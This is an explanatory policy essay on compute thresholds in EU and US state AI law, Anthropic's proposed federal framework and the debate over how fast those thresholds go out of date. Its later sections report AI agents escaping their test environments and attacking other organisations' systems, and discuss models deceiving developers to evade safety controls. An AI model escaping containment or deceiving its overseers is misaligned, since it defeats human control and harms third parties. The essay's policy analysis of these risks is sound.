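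Pistillo and Villalobos propose lowering the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 in the EU and 5 × 10^25 in the US, or to 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest savings. The evidence for such specific numbers is thin. Much of it comes from small models such as BERT and GPT-2, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure equivalent savings in compute.

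### Distilled models

When one model (the "student") learns from the outputs of another (the "teacher"), the European Commission does not count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, although that training contributes to what the student can do.

The Commission gives no reason, but two are likely. The student's developer often doesn't know how much compute was used to train another company's model. And if the parent's total counted, a model distilled from Grok 4 and small enough to run on a phone would be assigned about 5 × 10^26 operations. That would put it in the systemic-risk class, even though it would be far less advanced than the leading models.

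The compute used to generate a student model's training data counts toward the student's total if the data stays private. Suppose a parent model with 400 billion parameters, trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, generates two trillion tokens to train a student with 30 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes 1.6 × 10^24 operations, and training the student on them takes 3.6 × 10^23. The student's total is about 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the EU threshold of 10^25. Including the parent's training would raise it to 4.2 × 10^25.

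The exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the Commission apparently thinks a parent and its student can be the same model. This probably depends on how the provider makes the student. If it trims the parent's weights and retrains them, the student looks like a later stage of the parent's lifecycle and would share its classification. If it trains the student from scratch in a separate large run, the student would start its own lifecycle. A company could therefore have different duties for two small models of equal ability.

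Pistillo and Villalobos treat distillation as a loophole, along with two related methods from reinforcement learning. In "kickstarting", a trained system guides a new one, which may come to outperform it. In "reincarnation", developers reuse earlier training to speed up the next run. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that these techniques can cut the compute needed for a given capability up to tenfold.

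The tenfold figure is probably too high for distillation. It rests partly on students that are much smaller than their teachers, such as Orca, whose training took a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. A student ten times smaller than its teacher may also be less capable. Pistillo and Villalobos find that the best distilled models need 60% less compute than ordinary models of equal performance, a factor of 2.5. The tenfold figure has better support for the reinforcement-learning methods, where one experiment matched a system trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps.

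They offer two remedies. The first is to regulate any student whose teacher is above the threshold, whatever the student's size. The second is to lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^25 in the US and 10^24 in the EU. The first would burden developers of small, weak models. The second would catch the student in the example above, but many developers now train partly on text written by larger models, so the lower threshold might soon apply to almost all of them.

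Pistillo and Villalobos also worry that a company could train a powerful teacher model, never release it and sell only its students. The AI Act may already cover this case. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Using a model to teach a commercial one could qualify, although the Commission doesn't mention it as an example.

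### Compute spent after training

Developers can also improve results by using more compute for each request, for instance by having the model write many answers and choose the best. Neither the EU nor the US threshold includes this compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The gains continue further in mathematics and coding.

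They recommend converting the extra compute into its training equivalent and adding it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 per request, and a developer raises this to 10^15. They call this a thousandfold increase, but it is ten-thousandfold, so they probably meant 10^14. They treat a thousandfold increase as equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute, which brings the total to 10^26 operations.

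The larger difficulty is that this compute depends on how someone uses the model. The same weights could be below the threshold for a user who wants one quick answer and above it for a user who asks for a thousand attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos expect cost to limit the problem, because a developer would pay the extra cost with every request. Cost is less of a limit when the user needs only a few very good answers, as someone looking for a software flaw might.

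### Measuring the change in behaviour

All these rules use compute to estimate how much a model has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing the model before and after modification instead. Outside experts wrote the paper for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. The expert group's work informed the guidelines, according to the European Commission (2025).

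One proposal is to score the original and modified models in four broad areas of ability and add up the differences to get the distance between them. If the original scores 3, 4, 2 and 5 and the modified model scores 3.5, 4, 3 and 5, the distance is 1.5. If another company later raises the second score by one point, the distance from the original becomes 2.5. The distances add up as long as later changes don't undo earlier ones, so companies could not hide a large change by making it in small steps.

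They also consider comparing answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Their preferred measure corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 when two models always make the same choices, 0 when they agree no more than independent models would, and −1 when they disagree completely. It can reveal changes that the broad scores miss, since two models can be equally good overall and get different questions wrong. However, the result depends heavily on the questions chosen.

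Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the broad scores because general-purpose models are defined by their range. But a company could fine-tune a model to be expert in one dangerous subject and barely change its broad scores. Comparing models question by question in that subject would be a better test, and Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this method could be used to look for changes in specific fields. They do not try to decide when a modification changes a model's systemic risk.

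Testing takes more work than counting, so they also examine whether simple measures such as compute, cost or the amount of data could predict the change. They think this is hard without knowing the method used. Some fine-tuning methods adjust only a small set of added parameters and cost less than retraining the whole model. Removing skills is also much easier than adding them. Storing a model's parameters with fewer bits can change its behaviour without any training, so a compute test would miss it.

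Pacchiardi and colleagues propose an experiment for each common modification method. Researchers would apply the method at different strengths to several models, measure how much the scores changed, and set a compute limit only if compute predicted the change well. They think a regulator could start with a few popular methods, such as fine-tuning, distillation and quantisation (using fewer bits per number), which they believe account for most modified models. The European Commission cites no such experiment for its one-third threshold, which rests on an "expectation" that a modification of that size will bring a significant change. However, Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the limits for behavioural change to policymakers, so their method could not yet replace the one-third test.

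## State laws and the 2026 dispute over lowering the US line

The federal government has had no compute threshold for AI models since January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order. State legislators copied its 10^26 threshold into their own bills, usually alongside a dollar amount. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a national threshold of 10^25. People then argued over whether 10^26 still covers the most capable models, and whether 10^25 would burden start-ups.

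### SB 1047 and its two numbers

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined the 10^26 line with a training cost above $100 million. He objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027. The agency could have changed the compute figures but not the dollar figures. If it missed its first deadline, the old compute figures would have stayed in force. The dollar amounts would only have risen with inflation, and an analysis by the California State Assembly pointed out that nobody could alter the $100 million test "except by future legislative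 action".

This would have left the agency little room to lower the line. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million on Heim and Koessler's assumptions and about $16 million at the rate that Meta and DeepSeek achieved. If the agency had cut the compute figure to 10^25, the bill still would not have covered a model just above it, because the model would have cost far less than $100 million. At those prices, $100 million pays for between 6 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test would have set a minimum in that range, and the minimum would have risen as computing got cheaper.

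### SB 53

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page reproduces its three main definitions:

- **A frontier model** is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
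- **A frontier developer** is anyone who has trained such a model or started to.
- **A large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

The revenue test decides how much of the law applies to a company. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the office a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Only they face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

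A start-up with $20 million in revenue that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations has to publish a transparency report but not a framework. A company with $5 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train does not have to publish either.

California's count is also narrower than the EU's. The statute lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but not the generation of synthetic data. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic training data. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 under the EU's count and 9 × 10^25 under California's list, just below California's line. The statute says the count "shall include" the listed items, so a court could decide that the list is not complete. But a company close to the line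 has an argument for leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data.

#### Who can change the definitions

The revenue test was a late addition. An earlier California State Assembly analysis describes a $100 million threshold, which a committee added to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The final law sets the threshold at $500 million.

According to a later analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators replaced that power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology, which can only make recommendations. Only the legislature can change SB 53's 10^26 threshold, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency reset its compute figure, and the European Commission can amend the EU's by delegated act.

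The department's report on the three definitions is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A developer can estimate compute before training, but outsiders can hardly check the figure. Revenue is easier to check, at least for companies that publish audited accounts. The department stopped taking public comments at the end of May 2026, before Anthropic published its proposal.

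### New York, Illinois and Michigan

The bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, A 6953, used the same figure of 10^26 operations. It combined this with tests of training cost, set at about $100 million for the largest models and $5 million for some smaller ones, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its tests may differ from the bill's. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

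Illinois enacted SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Because these laws mostly require disclosure, a badly placed threshold does less harm than it would in a licensing system. A company that is wrongly covered has to write some reports but can still release its model.

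Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. According to the Reason Foundation, it would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. The foundation warns that the states are taking different approaches.

### What a financial test can do

The main reason to add a financial test for companies to a compute threshold for models is that writing risk frameworks and answering regulators takes staff, which a company with $500 million in revenue can afford. Compute is a poor guide to whether a company can afford that staff, because investors may pay for a very large training run at a company with no sales.

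A revenue test also doesn't depend on how a company counts operations, and better algorithms don't weaken it, although inflation slowly does. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large company from avoiding the test by putting its model in a subsidiary that sells nothing.

A test of training cost adds less to a compute threshold. Cost depends mainly on the number of operations, so the test mostly repeats the threshold in dollars, at a price per operation that changes every year.

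Financial tests do not measure how dangerous a model is, because small and rich companies alike can train dangerous or harmless ones. SB 53's test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no product is not a large frontier developer, regardless of its model's size. Anthropic's proposal includes a test of research spending, which would cover that laboratory.

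| Measure | Compute line (FLOP) | Financial test |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only |
| New York bill A 6953 | 10^26 | Training cost of about $100 million, or $5 million for some smaller models |
| Michigan House Bill 4668 | None | $100 million spent in a year and $5 million on one model |
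| Anthropic's framework of June 2026 | 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year |

### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic published its "Advanced AI Framework" in June 2026 and later shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an article by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the framework would apply only to companies that train very large models and also pass one of the two financial tests. A company that passes neither test would have no duties under the framework, whereas SB 53 uses its financial test only to add duties.

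Anthropic's framework also differs from SB 53 in the revenue it counts, which is only revenue from AI, while SB 53 counts a company's gross revenue from all sources. A supermarket chain that trained a model above the compute line would be a large frontier developer in California because of its grocery sales. Under the framework it would be exempt unless it also earned $500 million from AI or spent $1 billion on AI research. The definition of AI revenue would matter a great deal for cloud companies, which rent out chips to AI developers, and for online shops that use AI to recommend products.

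The draft bill would require covered developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, and the department would have to persuade a federal judge.

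The bill would lower the national compute line and override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Baker Botts describes the text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress.

### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has served as President Trump's AI adviser, attacked the draft on X on 17 October 2026. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but warned that the bill, which sets its line at 10^25 operations, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

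Sacks is right that a training run of 10^25 operations is no longer at the frontier. The largest known run used about 50 times as much compute, and a well-funded start-up can afford a run just above that threshold. If compute were the only test, the bill would cover many small companies within a few years.

The financial test in Anthropic's framework would exempt nearly all of them. A start-up with $50 million in AI revenue and $200 million in research spending would have no duties even if it trained a model with 10^27 operations. A company would have to pay for at least 60 runs of 10^25 operations in a year to meet the $1 billion spending test through training alone.

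Whether this answers Sacks depends on the bill's wording. The law firm Baker Botts describes the financial test as part of the June framework and doesn't expressly say that the bill repeats it, but it does say that the bill borrows language from California's recent AI laws. Sacks's objection would be a good one if Anthropic copied SB 53's structure along with its wording, because every developer above 10^25 would then have some duties and the financial test would only decide which of them had the rest.

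The word "eventually" is also partly justified even if the bill keeps the framework's test. A company with $60 million in AI revenue that doubles its sales every year passes $500 million in a little over three years. Many successful start-ups don't train large models, but they may fine-tune open ones. If the bill counts compute the way SB 53 does, adding later training to the original total, a company that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B might be treated as having a model trained with more than 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That would put the company above a 10^25 line, though not a 10^26 line, even if it had never paid for a large training run.

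The bill could come to cover a fair number of fast-growing AI software companies, though far fewer than "most of Silicon Valley", and each would have half a billion dollars in AI revenue by then. Congress could deal with most of the remaining problem by raising the revenue threshold over time and not counting compute that another company paid for.

### Claude models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations. McCandlish co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws that the European Commission cites for its counting formula. He gave no totals and did not explain what Anthropic had counted.

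If he used California's method, most of Anthropic's 2026 releases are not frontier models under SB 53, and the company had no legal duty to publish transparency reports on them. Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer, because "most" suggests that at least one of its models is above the line. In that case, it would still need a risk framework.

If he counted only pre-training, the statement means much less. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is below 10^26 by that method but above it under SB 53, which counts both. The compute used for reinforcement learning has grown so quickly that this could easily be true of a model released in 2026.

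The statement helps Anthropic's argument for a lower line, and nobody outside the company has checked it. It also makes Anthropic look good by implying that the company gets strong results from relatively little compute. But it is consistent with Epoch AI's earlier central estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, which was also well below 10^26. If other companies have also kept their models below the line, Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 is probably too high.

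McCandlish's disclosure is a good argument that 10^26 is too high for a law about the most capable models, but a much weaker one for any particular lower number. It doesn't show that 10^25 is the right replacement. Without totals, it is unclear whether the Claude models took 2 × 10^25 operations or 9 × 10^25, so a threshold of 5 × 10^25 might cover all of them or none.

Others had criticised the 10^26 line soon after SB 53 became law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that it would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, even though a US government testing centre had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar American models. A count of operations does not directly measure how weak a model's safeguards are, which is the concern with DeepSeek, or how strong its capabilities are, which is the concern with Claude.

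### The California review and the Hugging Face breach

McCandlish also said a recent California review found that relying on the 10^26 threshold had excluded incidents like the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing website.

He probably meant *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that California's Government Operations Agency published on 16 November 2026. Newsom had ordered it in September after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. Four outside experts advised on it.

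SB 53 could have missed the breach for reasons other than compute. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the law sets a high bar for the incidents that companies must report. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury, as the National Law Review explains. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for events on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts found nothing on that scale in the incidents that the leading companies had disclosed. For an attack that hurt nobody, a compute line of 10^25 would have made no difference to either category.

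Compute could have mattered for another category, in which a frontier model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. An agent that hid its escape from a test environment might qualify, but only if training its model took more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI doesn't publish training totals for its models, so outsiders can't confirm that the agents' models were below the line. The finding McCandlish described is therefore plausible, but it is at most half of the explanation.

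The report's recommendations mainly concern what companies must report and how quickly. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one. The deadline for most reports would fall from 15 days to two. None of the recommendations listed in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) would set a new compute line for models. If legislators adopt the wider reporting rule but keep the definition of a frontier model, an escape by a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could still go unreported.

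It is also unclear which companies the new rules would cover. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces baseline standards "for all AI developers", while *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News) describes requirements for major developers of advanced models. Legislators could settle this by using SB 53's definitions, in which case the 10^26 line would also limit which companies the new rules cover.

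#### A limit on the share of compute

The report proposes a new use for compute figures. Companies would have to disclose how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems that do AI research, and the state could cap that share. The worry is that AI systems could start designing their successors faster than people can follow.

A cap on the share of a company's compute used for AI-run research doesn't depend on the size of its models, as a training-compute threshold does. If a company had the equivalent of 500,000 H100s and the state capped AI-run research at 20%, the company could use up to 100,000 of them for that work. The state wouldn't have to decide how many operations make a model dangerous, and a company couldn't avoid the cap by training smaller models. But a company could relabel the work, since the line between a researcher using an AI assistant and an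 AI system doing research is blurry. Wiblin, who supports the cap, thinks the definition of AI-run research needs to be drafted with particular care. He also notes that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, did not mention the cap when he welcomed the report.

### How the number could change

The report's recommendations are not binding. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026. An ordinary law it passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, according to Wiblin. Legislators could make the law effective immediately with a two-thirds majority, or pass it in a special session, in which case it would take effect about three months after the session.

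The Department of Technology's review of SB 53's definitions is separate. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer and colleagues that advises on how to apply the current law, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write the report, has since become chief global affairs officer at Anthropic, the company proposing a lower line.

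SB 53 also requires the department to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as long as that fits the purposes of the state's act. If Congress passed Anthropic's bill with a 10^25 line, the department would have a strong reason to recommend the same figure for any parts of SB 53 that the bill left in force. Wiblin has heard in Washington that Congress is very unlikely to override state AI laws before its new members take their seats in January 2027.

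## Where lawyers and engineers disagree about a fixed number

The main published arguments about compute thresholds don't divide by profession, despite the common claim that lawyers want fixed numbers and engineers don't. In *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, want a clear threshold but doubt that operations are the right thing to count. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the AI researcher Sara Hooker would also keep a threshold, but one that is updated every year and combines several measures. Heim and Koessler, who defend counting operations, work at a policy institute. Three publications are too few to represent two professions, but they suggest that someone's job is a poor guide to their view.

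### Why a lawyer would want a number

A fixed number lets a company know in advance whether a law will cover its model. A company planning a run of 8 × 10^25 operations can work out before it books any chips that California's law won't treat the model as a frontier model. It doesn't need a legal opinion on whether the model will be "dangerous". Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn accept this argument because they think a qualitative test with several parts "would create too much uncertainty and chill innovation".

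A fixed number also helps with equal treatment. An official applying a vague standard can go easy on a familiar company and be strict with a foreign one, whereas under a fixed threshold two companies with the same compute count should get the same answer. But models with equal counts don't always pose equal risk. Hooker points out that a model needs more compute for each extra language it covers. A developer serving forty languages could therefore cross the threshold with a model that is no better in any of them than a rival's English-only model below the threshold is in English.

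The third advantage is that a fixed number takes little work to enforce, since a regulator can rule out most models from a few figures. Heim and Koessler show that other regulators work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant has passed a certain concentration, and studies the site in depth only if it has. The EU's data protection law, by contrast, requires an impact assessment from anyone who processes personal data "on a large scale" and leaves member states to define that phrase. They have chosen different thresholds, so a company that works in several countries has to check each country's.

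A fixed threshold also exempts developers whose models fall below it from the rules it triggers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after the veto of California's SB 1047 in 2024, calls compute thresholds the best tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. That is right if the alternative is a law that covers every developer, but less convincing if it is another kind of threshold, such as one based on revenue.

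### The lawyers' case against this number

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn write that rules based on operations will always miss some risky models and cover some harmless ones. Any fixed threshold has this problem, so the important questions are how often it misclassifies models and what happens when it does. Under the AI Act, the provider of a harmless model above 10^25 operations can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a risky model below that threshold. California's SB 53 allows neither correction, so the objection is much stronger against SB 53 than against the AI Act.

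They also expect the thresholds to become obsolete as developers adopt more efficient designs. Besides mixture-of-experts models, they mention state space models, which use a running summary of the text instead of handling each token separately. Another example is Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard transformers after training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

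These examples show that training a model to a given ability takes less compute over time, but not that the leading models will fall below the threshold. Developers have mostly used these efficiency gains to build better models, and the largest known training runs kept growing. The models most likely to fall below the threshold belong to developers a year or two behind the leaders. These developers can match an older frontier model with far fewer operations than its training took.

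Another worry is that the thresholds will steer developers away from designs that need a lot of compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn say that a government that wants models to use less energy should legislate for that openly. They are right about the principle, but the thresholds probably have little effect on design. Renting the compute for Meta's and DeepSeek's runs would have cost $16 million per 10^25 operations. At that rate, a design that halves a run of 10^26 operations saves about $80 million, and most developers would look for savings that large without a reporting duty.

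Their last scenario is a developer that stops training just below the line to avoid regulation and releases a model that is more biased and error-prone than it had to be. This could happen, but only at a company very close to the line, because further training to correct a model's behaviour has usually taken little compute. A company at 9.95 × 10^24 operations might skip some of that training to stay out of the EU's systemic-risk class, but one at 7 × 10^24 would have no reason to.

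Sandra Wachter makes a related complaint in a *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* article that Pistillo and Villalobos quote. She argues that a threshold encourages companies to optimise models to fall under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". Some of the sharpest criticism of the fixed number has come from people writing for lawyers.

### The technical case for counting operations

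Heim and Koessler list six useful features of training compute. It roughly tracks risk. It is easy to measure, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it. It is hard to reduce without making the model worse. It rises with cost, so a high threshold mostly affects companies with large budgets.

Several of these features look better when compared with the alternatives. Compute is a single quantity, whereas the quality of training data has many aspects that nobody knows how to add up. Benchmarks go out of date within a few years, but the unit of compute, an operation, stays the same. A company can also train a model to do badly on a particular test without losing the ability it is supposed to measure, whereas cutting compute without changing its methods gives it a weaker model.

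A cloud provider can check a model's training compute without seeing the model, so outside checks of compute expose less of a company's work than checks of capabilities, which require access to the model. Heim and Koessler worry that publishing the results of capability checks could reveal how far a company's methods have advanced and so intensify competition.

A fixed threshold gives small developers less protection as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, a run of 10^26 operations that cost $70 million would cost about $26 million three years later.

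Heim and Koessler don't think most AI rules should depend on compute, because bias in hiring depends on how an employer uses a system, a model of any size can infringe copyright, and ordinary civil and criminal liability should apply to everyone. Their position answers the complaint in *Beyond FLOPs* that counting operations does nothing about bias. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn mention Colorado's AI law as an alternative that doesn't count operations. It covers systems that help make consequential decisions in areas such as housing, employment and lending. That is a reasonable test for discrimination, but the ability to help someone design a virus wouldn't bring a model under the law.

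#### How the lines have drifted

Heim and Koessler sort thresholds by whether they fall above, at or below the frontier, meaning the largest existing models. In mid-2024 they put the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 operations. A threshold above the frontier covers only models that nobody has built yet, which are the hardest to predict. One at the frontier also lets a government check companies' claims about their best current models. A threshold of 10^24, below the frontier, would have been "a very cautious approach" and the most likely to burden harmless developers.

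The largest known training run has since reached about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the frontier still spans a factor of ten, it now starts at about 5 × 10^25. The 10^26 threshold, which was above every known model in 2023, now falls within that range, and the EU's 10^25 threshold falls below it. The EU therefore now has the kind of threshold that Heim and Koessler considered very cautious, although its legislators did not choose a threshold of that kind.

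### Hooker's critique

Hooker mainly argues that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She points out that neither the US order nor the AI Act justifies its choice of number. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn make the same criticism, which is still fair.

As evidence that bigger models aren't reliably better, she cites Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that easily outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. On a public leaderboard of open models that she also tracks, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in about two years.

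This evidence is weaker against compute thresholds than it looks, because it compares models by parameters and the thresholds count operations. Training a model with 8 billion parameters takes as many operations as training one with 176 billion if the developer uses 22 times as many tokens. Some small models improved because developers trained them for longer, and a count of operations would include that extra training. Hooker's point about better data and training methods still holds, since these improve performance without raising the count.

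Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next token, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Performance on real tasks is less regular. She notes that code generation has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. A regulator therefore can't say which dangerous abilities will appear at 10^26 operations.

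Heim and Koessler agree that nobody can say at what amount of compute risk begins, but they think this uncertainty is why regulators should require extra scrutiny of the largest models, which might be dangerous. They say Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds can and should do. She asks whether 10^26 marks the point where risk begins, while they claim only that it is a sensible place to start checking. Her objection applies to a law that treats the number as proof of danger, but not to one that uses it to decide whom to ask for test results.

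Hooker also argued in 2024 that no law explained how to count operations. The European Commission has since explained much of this in its 2025 guidelines, including how to count for fine-tuning and merged models. Hooker also asked whether to count all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model or only the active ones. Counting the active ones is mostly sufficient, because different tokens go to different experts, so a count of active parameters over all the tokens includes the work of training every expert.

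How a compute threshold should apply to systems of several models is still an open question. Many products pass a request through several models in turn, or let models use tools and work with each other. If a company combined five models of 6 × 10^24 operations each without merging their weights, none of them would reach the EU threshold, however capable the product was. Adding the five counts wouldn't obviously help, since five copies of a modest model aren't equivalent to one model with five times the training.

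#### The doubtful case of biology

Hooker is especially critical of the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded it about sixfold, and she sees no sign that such models are clearly riskier than earlier ones. The threshold also might not apply to some models that can work with biological sequences, such as Galactica, a general science model with 120 billion parameters, because those sequences were not the main part of its training data.

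Heim and Koessler, the main defenders of compute thresholds, share much of their critic's doubt about thresholds for biology models. Specialised biology models need roughly 100 times less compute than general ones, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover a great many developers. Data quality also matters more for these models, and researchers know little about how they scale.

#### A line that moves by itself

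Hooker argues that fixed limits work well for measures that follow stable patterns, such as birth weight or blood alcohol, whereas the compute used for AI models is very unevenly distributed and keeps changing. She proposes giving extra scrutiny each year to the top 5 to 10% of models on an index of several measures. The EU uses a similar relative threshold when it defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60% of the median.

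The percentage is harder to apply to models than to incomes because someone first has to decide which models count. Five percent of the 80,000 modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face would be 4,000 models, while 5% of the few dozen largest models would be two or three. A company could push its model down the ranking by releasing many small ones. Developers also wouldn't know before training whether a model would be in the top group, because that would depend on what competitors released.

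Heim and Koessler mention a simpler version, a threshold set at the size of the largest training run so far or at a tenth of that size. It has the same problem with notice, and companies often keep the size of their largest runs secret.

### How quickly 10^26 goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the number needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that first took C operations takes C ÷ r^t after *t* years. If *r* is 3, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 takes 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 4 × 10^24, in October 2026. If *r* is 6, it takes 10^26 ÷ 216, or about 5 × 10^23. Both figures are below the EU and California thresholds.

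The answer depends heavily on the rate, and estimates of the rate vary widely. The table applies several of these estimates to the same three years. Costs are calculated assuming $16 million per 10^25 operations.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Needed in October 2026 (FLOP) | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.3 × 10^25 | $20 million |
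| 3-fold | Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, rounded | 3.7 × 10^24 | $6 million |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI's 2025 estimate | 4.6 × 10^23 | $740,000 |
| 10-fold | Median of a less reliable method | 10^23 | $160,000 |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 4.6 × 10^20 | $740 |

The threefold rate rounds up the result of a 2024 Epoch AI study, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that two other sources roughly agree. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. But that paper measures the cost of running models, not training them, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems.

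Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines scores from many tests into one scale of capability and compares the trend with data on training compute. It concludes that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. This newer figure is at the top of the two- to sixfold range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The full paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also compared individual models directly. This gave annual reductions in the compute needed for the same performance that ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". For example, DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B five months later with 11.5 times fewer operations, equivalent to a 350-fold reduction over a year. Most of that gap probably reflects two companies using different methods at about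 the same time.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. For each level of a public index of AI ability, the analysis tracks over time the smallest training run to have reached that level. It then averages the trends across levels using subjective weights, which gives a halving time of two months.

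That rate can't plausibly have applied to the whole three years. A model with a billion parameters would use up 4.6 × 10^20 operations after training on about 77 billion tokens, and nobody expects a model that small to outperform GPT-4. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought the rate was too high because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and because benchmark questions leak into training data. The commenter also thought threefold was too low, because estimates based on pre-training leave out distillation and post-training.

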